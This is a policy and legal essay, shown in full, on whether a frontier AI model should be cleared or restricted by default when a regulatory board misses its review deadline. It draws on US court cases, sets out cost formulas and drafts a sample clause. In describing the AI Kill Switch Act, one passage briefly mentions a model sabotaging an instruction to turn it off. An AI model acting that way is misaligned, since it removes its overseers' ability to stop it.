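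Companies used automatic effectiveness during a shutdown that nobody had caused for that purpose, and the harm was probably small. The SEC checks whether a company has disclosed enough, not whether the investment is a good one. Companies remain liable for false statements in a filing that takes effect automatically, and the SEC can still issue an order stopping sales. For decades, companies' lawyers had added a sentence to filings to prevent automatic effectiveness, yet within a month of the shutdown it was a practical way to get to market. A clearance clause in an AI law could look just as harmless for years, while a well-run board decided every case by day 50, until a budget dispute in Congress sent the staff home and left cases undecided.

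### Who wants the board to fail?

The default outcome tells each side whether it needs a working regulator. The table sets this out for the 60-day board.

| If the board is silent on day 61 | Who gains from a weak board | What they might do | Who needs a strong board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic clearance | The developer, its customers, and officials who favour release | Send logs late, file several models together, cut the board's budget | People who fear the model |
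| Automatic restriction | People who want a halt, and rivals whose models the board has already cleared | Block nominees, demand further tests, oppose new funding | The developer |
| No change, with use allowed during the review | The developer, though a late finding may still come | Agree to repeated extensions | People who fear the model |
| No change, with use barred during the review | People who want a halt, and cleared rivals | Add to the queue, leave seats empty | The developer |

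Supporters and opponents of a model's release would not have equal chances to exploit vacancies at the regulator. Under automatic clearance, a president who favoured a company could help it just by nominating no members. Under automatic restriction, a few determined senators could keep models off the market by delaying confirmations. Either tactic would be far easier than passing a law to permit or ban the model, and neither the president nor the senators would have to defend a view on whether the model was dangerous.

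Automatic restriction gives companies a reason to support a well-staffed regulator. Drugs stayed unapproved until the FDA finished reviewing them, so slow reviews hurt the industry, which eventually agreed to pay for more reviewers. By 2008, company fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. AI developers would have the same reason if a missed deadline kept their models restricted, and they have more money to lobby with than their opponents. Under automatic clearance, they would have little reason to pay for anyone to examine them.

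The drawback is that the fees came with targets for review times. An industry that pays for a review will want it finished by a set date, and a board that depends on fees may become more willing to clear models on day 59, just before the deadline. Carpenter and the FDA's economists disagreed about whether this kind of pressure had made drugs less safe.

Board members would also respond to the default. Suppose the developer gave notice on 1 November, two of the five seats were empty, and a shutdown took three weeks out of December, so that the three remaining members returned on 28 December to half-finished tests. Under automatic clearance, a member who was happy to see the model released could say that the staff needed more time and let the date pass. A worried member would have to persuade a colleague to sign a finding that the evidence barely supported. Under automatic restriction, the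 worried member could wait, and the member who was happy with release would need the second signature.

In both versions, a board member who prefers the default outcome never has to write down a reason. An angry developer or an anxious public would see only the board's real shortage of people and time.

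## Can anyone challenge an outcome that nobody decided?

A default outcome lets board members avoid writing down their reasons, which makes the outcome hard to challenge in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside an "agency action" that is arbitrary, and they evaluate it by reading the agency's explanation. If the law clears a model on day 61 because the board never voted, there may be no action to set aside and no explanation to read. A group that fears the model could have sued to force a decision before the model was cleared, but afterward it needs a court to rule that the clearance itself was wrong.

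US courts at first refused to hear challenges to outcomes that nobody had decided, in disputes over phone and electricity companies. Congress then allowed such challenges for electricity rates. Automatically restricting an AI system when the regulator misses its deadline is different, because the developer can argue that the default itself violates the Constitution.

### Verizon wins on a tie

Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. By law, such a petition "shall be deemed granted" if the commission does not deny it in time. In 2006 one of the five seats was vacant, and the four commissioners split two to two on a draft that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The deadline passed, and the commission announced in a press release that the petition had been granted by operation of law.

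Sprint Nextel and other companies went to court, arguing that a tied vote normally leaves things as they are, so this one had denied the petition. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), Judge Randolph answered that the commission acts only by majority, so it had neither granted nor denied the petition, and that Congress had granted it by writing the clause.

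The challengers suggested the court could review the reasons of the two commissioners who had supported the draft. But those two had wanted to grant only part of the petition, so their reasons could not explain a default that gave Verizon all of it.

The challengers also warned that the commission could now avoid review of any petition it favoured by letting the deadline pass. The D.C. Circuit saw no sign of bad faith and thought Congress had accepted that consequence, but conceded that it would lack jurisdiction "in what may be the hardest cases". Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Ed Markey, responded by calling for written opinions and an end to approval by inaction, according to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*.

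An AI board could produce the same result. Suppose its staff drafted a decision that let a developer offer a model through its own servers but not publish the weights, and the board split two to two on the draft. Under automatic clearance, the developer could publish the weights too, and under the reasoning in *Sprint Nextel*, no court could review the outcome.

### A $3 billion electricity bill

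New England's electricity customers faced a similar problem in 2014. The region holds a yearly auction in which power companies commit to having capacity available three years later. In that February's auction, the cost of a year's capacity rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected that the prices resulted from market power, a seller's ability to push up the price.

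FERC had only four members at the time. Two wanted to examine whether the prices were reasonable, and two would have approved them. The 60 days ran out, and in September the commission's secretary issued a notice that the prices had taken effect.

In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge. The judges held that a deadlock was not agency action and that the secretary's notice only described the deadlock's effects. They also held that the commission had not unlawfully withheld a decision, because the law allowed but did not require it to hold a hearing. The challengers could still file a complaint against the prices now in force, but they would have to prove them unlawful.

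The court distinguished two other laws under which judges do review inaction. One governs the Federal Election Commission, which has six members, no more than three from one party, so ties are normal. That law lets people sue over the commission's "failure" to act on their complaints, and judges treat the statements of the members who voted to dismiss as the commission's reasons.

The other law covers casino agreements between tribes and states. An agreement counts as approved if the Interior Secretary doesn't act on it within 45 days, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the gaming statute. In *Amador County v. Salazar* (2011), the D.C. Circuit had read those words as requiring the Secretary to reject an unlawful agreement, which meant judges could review a failure to do so.

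A similar phrase in an AI law could make automatic clearance valid only for models that are actually below the threshold. The public could then challenge a mistaken clearance. But a judge might have to choose between measurements that the board had been unable to choose between, and the developer could lose its clearance long after building products that depend on it.

### Congress turns silence into an order

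The court in *Public Citizen* said that any remedy was up to Congress, which supplied one for electricity rates in 2018. If FERC lets the 60 days expire because its members are tied two to two, or because it lacks a quorum, the failure to act now counts as an order accepting the new rate. Each commissioner must also add a written statement of their views to the record. A challenger first asks FERC to reconsider and can go to court if the commission is still deadlocked 30 days later.

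The amendment covers only ties and missing quorums, not a commission that has enough members to decide but runs late. An AI law that copied it word for word would leave out one of the most likely reasons for missing the day 60 deadline.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, was the first court to review a rate under the amendment. In 2021, PJM, which runs the power grid for about 50 million people from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, had proposed a change to its capacity auctions. It wanted to exempt most state-subsidized power plants from a rule that set minimum bids for certain plants. FERC's four members tied, so the change took effect. Two of them defended it in an 86-page joint statement, and the other two explained separately why they would have rejected it.

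In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit rejected two arguments about how courts should review a rate change that took effect because the commission tied. Power companies argued that a tied commission has no reasons of its own, so a court must always find the result arbitrary. That rule would let anyone cancel a rate that had taken effect by default just by asking for review, and the commissioners' statements would serve no purpose. Utility regulators from Ohio and Pennsylvania wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether the change was reasonable, but judges would then be replacing the agency's judgement with their own.

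The court instead applied the same deferential test it would use for a majority decision. It read all three statements, found that the joint one gave adequate reasons supported by evidence, and upheld the change. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2024 (Farah, 2024, *Supreme Court denies case seeking to rein in FERC*).

This answer seems workable, but it gives the default a lot of influence over the lawsuit. Each pair of commissioners had two votes, yet the court deferred only to the pair whose view matched the default. If the law had blocked new rates in a tie, the same approach would presumably have favoured the other pair. Under an AI statute with this provision, the default would therefore determine which half of a divided board a judge should defer to.

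The approach also depends on having commissioners who can explain themselves. The Third Circuit left open whether a single commissioner's view could constitutionally prevail when there was no quorum. A board whose members all missed the deadline because of a shutdown might have no views on the model to record. In an earlier case, FERC lacked a quorum when a rate took effect. Once it had enough members again, it asked the court to send the case back and issued ordinary majority orders, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition*. As of May 2024, that was one of only two appeals under the amendment besides the Third Circuit case, so there is little experience with the approach.

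### When did nobody decide?

An order normally has a date, and challengers count their own deadline from it. The other appeal shows how much trouble can follow when there is no order.

A group of southeastern utilities filed a plan for a new electricity market on 11 August 2021 and asked for it to start on 12 October. FERC's commissioners tied, and the plan took effect. Opponents then had 30 days to ask the commission to reconsider. They filed on 12 November, and FERC rejected their requests as two days late because it counted from 11 October, the day it said it had failed to act.

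In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)* (2023), the D.C. Circuit noted that 11 October was Columbus Day, so FERC could have acted until the end of 12 October. Thirty days after that was 11 November, Veterans Day, so the opponents had until 12 November to file and had filed on time.

The court sent that part of the dispute back to FERC in July 2023 so the commission could consider objections it should have considered in 2021, but by then the market had been running for eight months. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the board's secretary to publish a notice on day 61 giving the date of the default and the last day to challenge it.

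### Restriction without a finding

If a deemed approval counts as a decision by Congress rather than the agency, an automatic restriction presumably does too. The developer then has no agency reasoning to challenge, but it can still argue that the law is unconstitutional.

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. The developer must first show that it has something the law protects. A company that already sells access to a model or uses it internally can point to an existing business. The claim is weaker for a new model that could not lawfully be sold without clearance, because courts protect existing entitlements more readily than the hope of getting one. Since 1962, drug companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, even when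 the agency is late.

In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered whether a person could lose a legal claim because a state agency missed a deadline. Laverne Logan, a shipping clerk in Illinois, said that his employer had fired him because of a disability. He complained to a state commission, which had 120 days to hold a fact-finding conference. The commission mistakenly scheduled it for five days after the deadline, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that this ended his claim. The US Supreme Court reversed. It held that the claim was Logan's property, and that a missed deadline by the state's own officials did not allow the state to take it away without hearing him.

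A developer restricted on day 61 could make a similar argument. The government would reply that Logan lost his claim permanently, while the developer only has to wait, and that the restriction, unlike the loss of Logan's claim, protects the public from danger. Both are fair points, but they get weaker the longer the restriction lasts. If competitors will overtake the model in four months, an open-ended restriction could cost the developer most of the model's value.

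Congress also has more freedom when it writes a rule for a whole class. Nobody was entitled to a personal hearing before the 1984 ban on burying solvents. The board, by contrast, must judge one company's model on disputed facts, the kind of case in which hearings matter most.

### What a prompt hearing would fix

The government can sometimes impose a restriction first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him on the test result before a hearing. But the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case. The Court held that this violated due process.

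In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a challenge to a suspension. A federal regulator had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with a crime. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court accepted this wait partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause.

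In both cases there was some finding against the person, a laboratory test or an indictment. An automatic restriction might rest only on a missed deadline and the developer's own notice that its model could be close to the threshold. A statute would be easier to defend if it imposed the restriction only after the board's staff had published a preliminary finding, and if it then guaranteed a quick hearing, as the FRONTIER Act would after an emergency order.

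Suppose the restriction began on day 61, the developer asked for a hearing the next day, and an official had to rule by day 80. The developer could present its test results while the model still had commercial value. The ruling would also give a court reasoning to review, which the default does not. But a hearing before the same deadlocked or understaffed board would be useless, so the statute would have to name someone else, such as an administrative judge from another agency.

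The hearing wouldn't settle what the measurements mean. If the estimates were as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, both sides might be unable to prove their case, and the side with the burden of proof would lose. Congress would have to decide which side has that burden.

### The censor who takes too long

The government would have less freedom to make that choice if the First Amendment's protection of free speech applied to the model. The main case on delay is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, although the state agreed that they would have licensed it. He objected to the system itself, because a cinema owner who was refused a licence had to sue and could not show the film in the meantime. In one earlier case, the owner had waited four months for a first court ruling and another six for the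 appeal.

The Supreme Court ruled for Freedman and set conditions for any such system. The censor has a short, fixed period to either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court applied some of these conditions to a city's licences for sex shops and adult cinemas. The police had 30 days to decide, but businesses also had to pass inspections that had no deadline, so officials could postpone a licence indefinitely.

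Under the *Freedman* rules, the AI board could keep an automatic restriction in place only by filing a lawsuit soon after day 60, perhaps within ten days, and persuading a judge that the restriction was justified. If the board did nothing, the restriction would end after that short delay and the developer could release the model.

Not every permit for expressive activity needs these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city deciding who could hold large events in its parks did not have to go to court after each refusal, because the permit rules did not depend on what people would say there. Whether the AI law needs the safeguards might therefore depend on how it describes the threshold. A threshold for how well a model can break into computers concerns what the model does, but if the threshold were for how well it explains making a pathogen, a developer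 could argue that the government was censoring information.

### Are model weights speech?

Developers would start with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other.

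The panel also found that the licensing rules failed the *Freedman* test. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral, and applicants could not get ordinary court review. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which also relied on export law, is open to a similar complaint.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than it appears. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected as a way of exchanging ideas about programming, but said that courts must also consider what the code does.

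Weights are harder to fit into this argument. They are billions of numbers produced by training, and no programmer writes them or can read them as an explanation of anything. In a 2024 essay for *Lawfare*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein used this difference to argue that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Researchers could reply that they learn a great deal by analyzing published weights, and that some of them share their work by publishing weights. That is a good reason to protect research, but most people who download a model probably just want to run it.

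A court could accept that model weights are partly speech and still allow the restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that national security justified the law.

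The argument over whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is more evenly balanced. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, largely because people have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the outputs don't communicate any person's message, because developers don't know what a model will write.

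In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a case a mother had brought against Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to hold that it was, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

The developer's best argument seems to be that a restriction violates users' speech rights, since millions of people read and write with these models. But users would still have all the existing models if one new model were restricted, so the restriction is more like delaying a new printing press than banning a book. A judge would probably take the speech claim more seriously if the restriction had no end date.

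### Training and internal use

The speech argument is much weaker when a law restricts training or internal use, because the developer is not publishing anything. Training a model means running calculations in a data centre, and having it design its successor is closer to operating a machine than to speaking. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information can count as speech. But almost every modern business creates information, and the government can still regulate a laboratory even though it writes up its experiments.

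A badly drafted ban could still stop employees from using the model for any purpose, which would cover an engineer drafting an article as well as a thousand agents running experiments. A ban limited to automated AI research would avoid most of this overreach.

The due-process claim, by contrast, may be strongest for internal use, because the restriction stops work that was lawful the day before. A company that can't release a new model loses no existing customers, but a company whose researchers use a model every day would start losing money on day 61. A prompt hearing therefore matters most for the restriction that raises the fewest free-speech concerns.

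## Which default suits an AI threshold?

Automatic restriction makes most sense when a developer wants to publish a model's weights or use the model to automate AI research, because both are hard to undo. It makes less sense when the developer only wants to offer the model to a limited group of customers through its own servers. The right default depends on how likely a model is to have crossed the threshold when the board misses its deadline, how much harm the model could do, and how damaging a delay would be.

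### Why restrict a model nobody has judged?

Restricting a harmless model by mistake is easier to correct than clearing a dangerous one. If the law restricts a harmless model on day 61 and the board clears it on day 90, the developer has lost a month of sales. But if the law clears a dangerous model and the developer publishes the weights, a finding on day 90 comes too late to withdraw them.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, points out that testing a leading model requires access to the model, current testing methods and the developers' own experts, none of which the US government has. A default of restriction would remove the developer's incentive to withhold information from the board.

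Hardly anyone in AI policy seems to have argued openly for restricting a model just because the regulator is late with its first finding. The closest example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 23 July with a sponsor from each party (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to shut a model down after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, such as the model sabotaging an instruction to turn it off.

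The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The bill sets no end date for the order, although the developer could ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The Secretary's silence would therefore prolong a restriction, but only after an official had made a finding against the model.

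Other proposals suggest a similar answer but don't settle the question. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) called for permits for advanced AI, and a developer that needs a permit normally has to wait for it. A 2025 Senate bill addresses the information problem. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply. If that worked, a board would have less need for a default that punished secrecy.

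### Why let it go ahead?

OpenAI supports automatic clearance. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a deadline set by law. If CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

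OpenAI would benefit from this rule, but there are good reasons for it. A developer cannot control whether the government has enough staff or whether Congress passes a budget. If a missed deadline kept the model off the market, officials could stop a product without having to say that it was dangerous.

Events in 2026 make that worry more than theoretical. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. Officials who could block a model by doing nothing could show favouritism even more easily. The think tank still wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily,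 with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, and it does not conclude that silence should clear a model.

Uncertainty about the threshold is another reason for clearance. Khan says there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A vague threshold would cover some harmless models, and restricting them would hurt potential users as well as the company's sales. For example, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help a hospital fix its systems before criminals attack them.

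Rivals abroad, meanwhile, will keep working whatever an American board does. Senator Ted Cruz makes this argument for his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, he warns that if the United States falls behind, other countries' values will shape AI.

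Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* says the bill would give an agency 90 days to decide on a waiver or ask for more time. If the agency did neither, the director of the White House science office could presume that it had no objection. A waiver would last two years, with renewals for up to a decade. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes a statement from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which objects that silence would grant these waivers automatically. That is slightly too strong if the director still has to choose to presume no objection, but either way the agency would have lost its chance to object.

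The race argument is stronger against a long restriction than a short one. If a foreign rival is a year behind, a 60-day wait uses up about a sixth of the lead, while an open-ended wait could use up all of it.

A missed deadline would also matter less under OpenAI's proposal than it seems to, because CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time and found a serious danger. It could only recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would therefore lose only the evaluation. Khan argues that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, so it would mean little until the agency could keep up with every major release. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it would not make the evaluations mandatory until CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

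OpenAI's proposal also includes a mild restriction, which is that federal agencies would stop using leading models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might therefore be unable to sell it to the government until a recognised evaluator had tested it. That would give a company with large federal contracts a good reason to help CAISI finish.

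### What each mistake costs

A simple formula shows how much the choice depends on the size of the possible harm. Let *p* be the chance that the model is over the threshold, given that the board has stayed silent. *H* is the loss if a model over the threshold runs unrestricted, and *D* is the loss from restricting a harmless one.

If the law clears the model, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the law restricts it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Restriction costs less when

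*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

The figures here are invented. Suppose restricting a harmless model for 60 days costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, so *D* is $1.2 billion, and suppose *H* is $100 billion. The break-even chance is then 1.2 divided by 101.2, or about 1.2%. The law should restrict the model even if 98 out of every 100 models in its position would turn out to be harmless.

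If *H* is only $2 billion, the break-even chance is 1.2 divided by 3.2, or 37.5%. The law should then clear the model unless there is fairly strong reason to think it is over the threshold.

Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In this formula, that standard is right only if wrongly clearing a model causes the same loss as wrongly restricting one. If wrongly clearing a model is much worse, the law should restrict it on much weaker evidence.

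*H* is also an average, because most models over the threshold would not cause a disaster. Two people might agree that the worst outcome would cost $10 trillion. If one thinks such a model has a 1% chance of causing it, *H* is $100 billion. If the other thinks the chance is 0.02%, *H* is $2 billion. They would choose opposite defaults for any model with a *p* between 1.2% and 37.5%.

Existing bills do not settle the figure. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that current US bills define a catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. With an *H* of $1 billion, the break-even chance would be about 55%. But the bills set the minimum harm for an event to count as catastrophic, not the average harm such events would cause.

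### What the formula leaves out

A missed deadline can be evidence that a model is over the line. Easy cases take less time, so the models still undecided on day 60 are likely to be the harder ones. Suppose developers notify the board of 100 models, ten of which are over the line, and the board misses its deadline for five of those ten and for 18 of the other 90. Five of the 23 undecided models are then over the line, so *p* is about 22% for them, compared with 10% for the whole group. If a government shutdown stops all the reviews at once, a missed deadline is not evidence about any particular model, and *p* stays at 10%.

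The default also changes which cases the board leaves undecided. Under automatic clearance, a worried board would hurry to make findings against dangerous models. If it caught four of the five it would otherwise have missed, only one of the 19 undecided models would be over the threshold, or about 5%. Under automatic restriction, members could leave dangerous models undecided because the restriction would apply anyway. Eight of the ten dangerous models might then reach day 61 undecided, along with the same 18 harmless ones, which would make *p* about 31%.

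Suppose *H* is $10 billion, so the break-even chance is about 11%. Each default, clearance or restriction, would then look right under a law that already used it. A drafter would have to compare the total losses instead.

| | Automatic clearance | Automatic restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided models over the line | 1 | 8 |
| Undecided harmless models | 18 | 18 |
| Loss from the default | $10 billion | $21.6 billion |

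Clearance costs $11.6 billion less than restriction, but a hurried board might also make findings against harmless models. If it wrongly restricted ten of them for 60 days each, the advantage would disappear. Developers might cooperate more under automatic restriction. If that cut the number of harmless models restricted from 18 to eight, restriction would cost $9.6 billion, slightly less than clearance. If *H* were $100 billion, one mistaken clearance would cost more than restricting all 18. Nobody has data on how an AI board would behave, so a drafter would have to guess the most important numbers.

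The formula also assumes that a restriction prevents the harm, when it may only postpone it. If the board never decides and the developer publishes the weights on day 151 anyway, the delay helps only if someone has used the time, for example to repair vulnerable software. Automatic restriction is therefore much more useful when a decision is likely to follow.

Rivals also reduce the benefit of restriction, because some of the harm might come from another company's model. If half of a $100 billion loss would happen anyway, restriction prevents only $50 billion of it, and the break-even chance rises only from 1.2% to 2.3%. But if *H* were $2 billion, halving it would raise the break-even chance from 37.5% to about 55%. The race argument is therefore strongest for people who already think the danger is modest.

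### Who should the default put pressure on?

Contract law offers another way to choose a default. Most of its default rules copy what the two sides would probably have agreed to. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a default should sometimes be one that a party would not want. They called this a penalty default, and its purpose is to make a party with important information reveal it to get better terms.

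One of their examples was the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A mill sent its broken crankshaft to an engineer to copy, and the carrier delivered it late. The owners could not recover the profits they lost while the mill stood idle, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft. Under that rule, a customer with unusually urgent goods has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then charge more or take extra care.

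The developer of an AI model is the better-informed party because it has the test logs and knows how its staff use the system. A default that restricted the model would push developers of harmless models to share their logs, as it did with Lipton's mortgage lenders. The board could then reasonably become more suspicious of developers that withheld theirs.

A penalty default works only if the party under pressure can fix what is causing the delay. A developer can hand over a missing log, but it cannot break a regulator's tied vote or bring employees back during a shutdown. On a question as hard as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the developer may not know the answer either.

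Automatic clearance would put the risk on the public without penalising the board, even though the board's better knowledge of why it is late seems to favour this default. In *Hadley*, by contrast, the owners who had failed to speak up lost the money. Chemical law did make the late agency pay a refund, but the refund was too small to make much difference. Requiring the chair to explain each missed deadline publicly, under their own name, might put more useful pressure on the board.

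It makes sense for the default to depend on whether the developer's file is complete. If the developer has not supplied what the law requires, the default should count against it. Once the file is complete, the developer has done its part, and any restriction needs a better justification than the regulator's failure to decide on time.

OpenAI's proposal uses the phrase "other constraints," which is broad enough that a developer might claim the benefit of a delay it had helped to cause. Anthropic's June framework (2026), by contrast, is close to a penalty default against the developer. It would require developers to have an independent evaluator review their models. If the review was missing, or the evaluator had too little time or access, a government agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem.

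Anthropic does not say what should happen if the agency is late. One of its suggested safeguards would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and another would require it to go to court. If the agency did nothing, the developer could presumably carry on. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains this caution by saying that the government needs the power to stop dangerous releases, but that it must not become "overly broad or heavy-handed".

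### Training, internal use, release and weights

The losses differ a great deal depending on what the developer wants to do. The table gives invented figures for a two-month restriction.

| Activity | *D* | *H* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a training run | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | 23% |
| Use the model for AI research | $0.9 billion | $30 billion | 2.9% |
| Offer it to a limited group of customers | $1.2 billion | $5 billion | 19% |
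| Publish the weights | $0.3 billion | $100 billion | 0.3% |

If *p* is 10%, the developer may finish training the model and release it to a limited group of customers, but may not use it for AI research or publish its weights. If *p* is 22%, the law should stop the limited release too. Different figures could change any of these answers, but the reasons for restricting some activities before others are fairly solid.

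Training is the easiest stage to pause safely, because a developer can save a copy of the unfinished model and continue later. The main cost is expensive computers standing idle. But regulators usually have less reason to pause training. An unfinished model has no customers, and a board can test it only by examining saved copies. The remaining dangers are theft of the weights and accidents when training gives the model access to outside systems. The law could address these by requiring good security and isolation while allowing the run to finish.

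Internal research is a harder case. OpenAI's pre-release evaluation would not cover it, although the company also proposes periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, had a similar gap because it defined deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, a developer could have used a model internally for a year to design its successors without deploying it.

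For a threshold on automating AI research, this activity matters most, and the possible loss is large even if no customer ever sees the model. *H* is also harder to estimate here than anywhere else, because speeding up research does not cause a disaster by itself. Someone who thinks faster research is mostly good might put *H* close to zero, and the formula would then favour clearance.

A developer under a restriction can go back to its previous model, which the AI Kill Switch Act includes among the measures officials should consider. The developer then loses only the difference between what the two models can do, not the whole value of AI to the company. A statute can also reduce the loss by stopping only automated research and letting staff use the model for ordinary work.

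A limited release through the developer's own servers is the best candidate for going ahead by default, because the developer can still withdraw the model. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June 2026, and the Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that by 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch. Most customers can tolerate a twelve-day wait. But if officials choose the customers, the risk of favouritism returns, so the law should set the criteria for choosing them.

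Publishing the weights has the lowest break-even chance because nobody can reverse it, and because a developer can usually earn money from hosted access in the meantime. Waiting is harder on outside researchers, who cannot study the weights until they are published, and on companies whose whole business is open models. Even if *D* were ten times the figure in the table, the break-even chance would be only about 3%. The 2024 bill nevertheless treated open-source release like any other deployment. The free-speech objection is also strongest against a restriction on publishing, so such a restriction needs a firm end date and quick access to a judge.

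### What a clause has to settle

A default clause can fail because of small omissions. The 2024 bill gave officials 90 days for a first review, but the period began only when they *accepted* the developer's notice. An overloaded office could have postponed the deadline by not accepting notices. The bill also let officials ban a release only after they had reviewed it and found the risks insufficiently mitigated. They then had to tell the developer within five days of finishing the review.

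The sample clause below is for the hypothetical board. It uses several of the intermediate designs and restricts the two activities with the lowest break-even chances.

| What the law must settle | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| When the clock starts | The 60 days start when the file contains every item on the board's published list. The developer has 30 days after its notice to complete the file. If it doesn't, the day-61 restrictions apply until it does. |
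| Who may toll it | Only a hearing officer from another agency, once, for up to 20 days, if the board needs something that was not on the list. The officer also settles disputes about whether the file is complete. |
| What it restricts | The developer may not publish the weights during the review. From day 61, it also may not use the model for AI research. It may finish a training run and may serve the customers it already had on the day of its notice, with full records and a tested way to shut the model down. |
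| How long | The restrictions that begin on day 61 end after day 150 unless a federal court extends them. |
| Who may end it early | A majority of the board, or the hearing officer, who must rule within 20 days if the developer asks. |
| What happens without a quorum | A tie, a lack of members or a shutdown counts as no finding. The hearing officer keeps working, paid from fees that developers have already contributed. |

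At the hearing, the board's staff would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that the model had crossed the threshold. This standard is lower than showing that it probably had, which fits the low break-even chances for research and weights. The ban on publishing during the review is necessary because a developer could otherwise publish on day 5 and make the rest of the process pointless.

Only a court could extend the restrictions past day 150, so a board that kept failing to decide could not make them permanent. Anthropic suggests something similar for emergencies, with temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. Limiting sales to existing customers stops officials from picking favourites, but it puts start-ups at a disadvantage, since they might have no customers on the day they give notice while an established company might have millions. The law could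 let a new company name a small group of first customers.

### A tied vote

Suppose the file is complete on 1 March and the board splits two to two on 28 April. The tie does not count as a finding, so the restrictions begin on 1 May, the day after the deadline. The developer keeps its existing customers and returns to its previous model for research.

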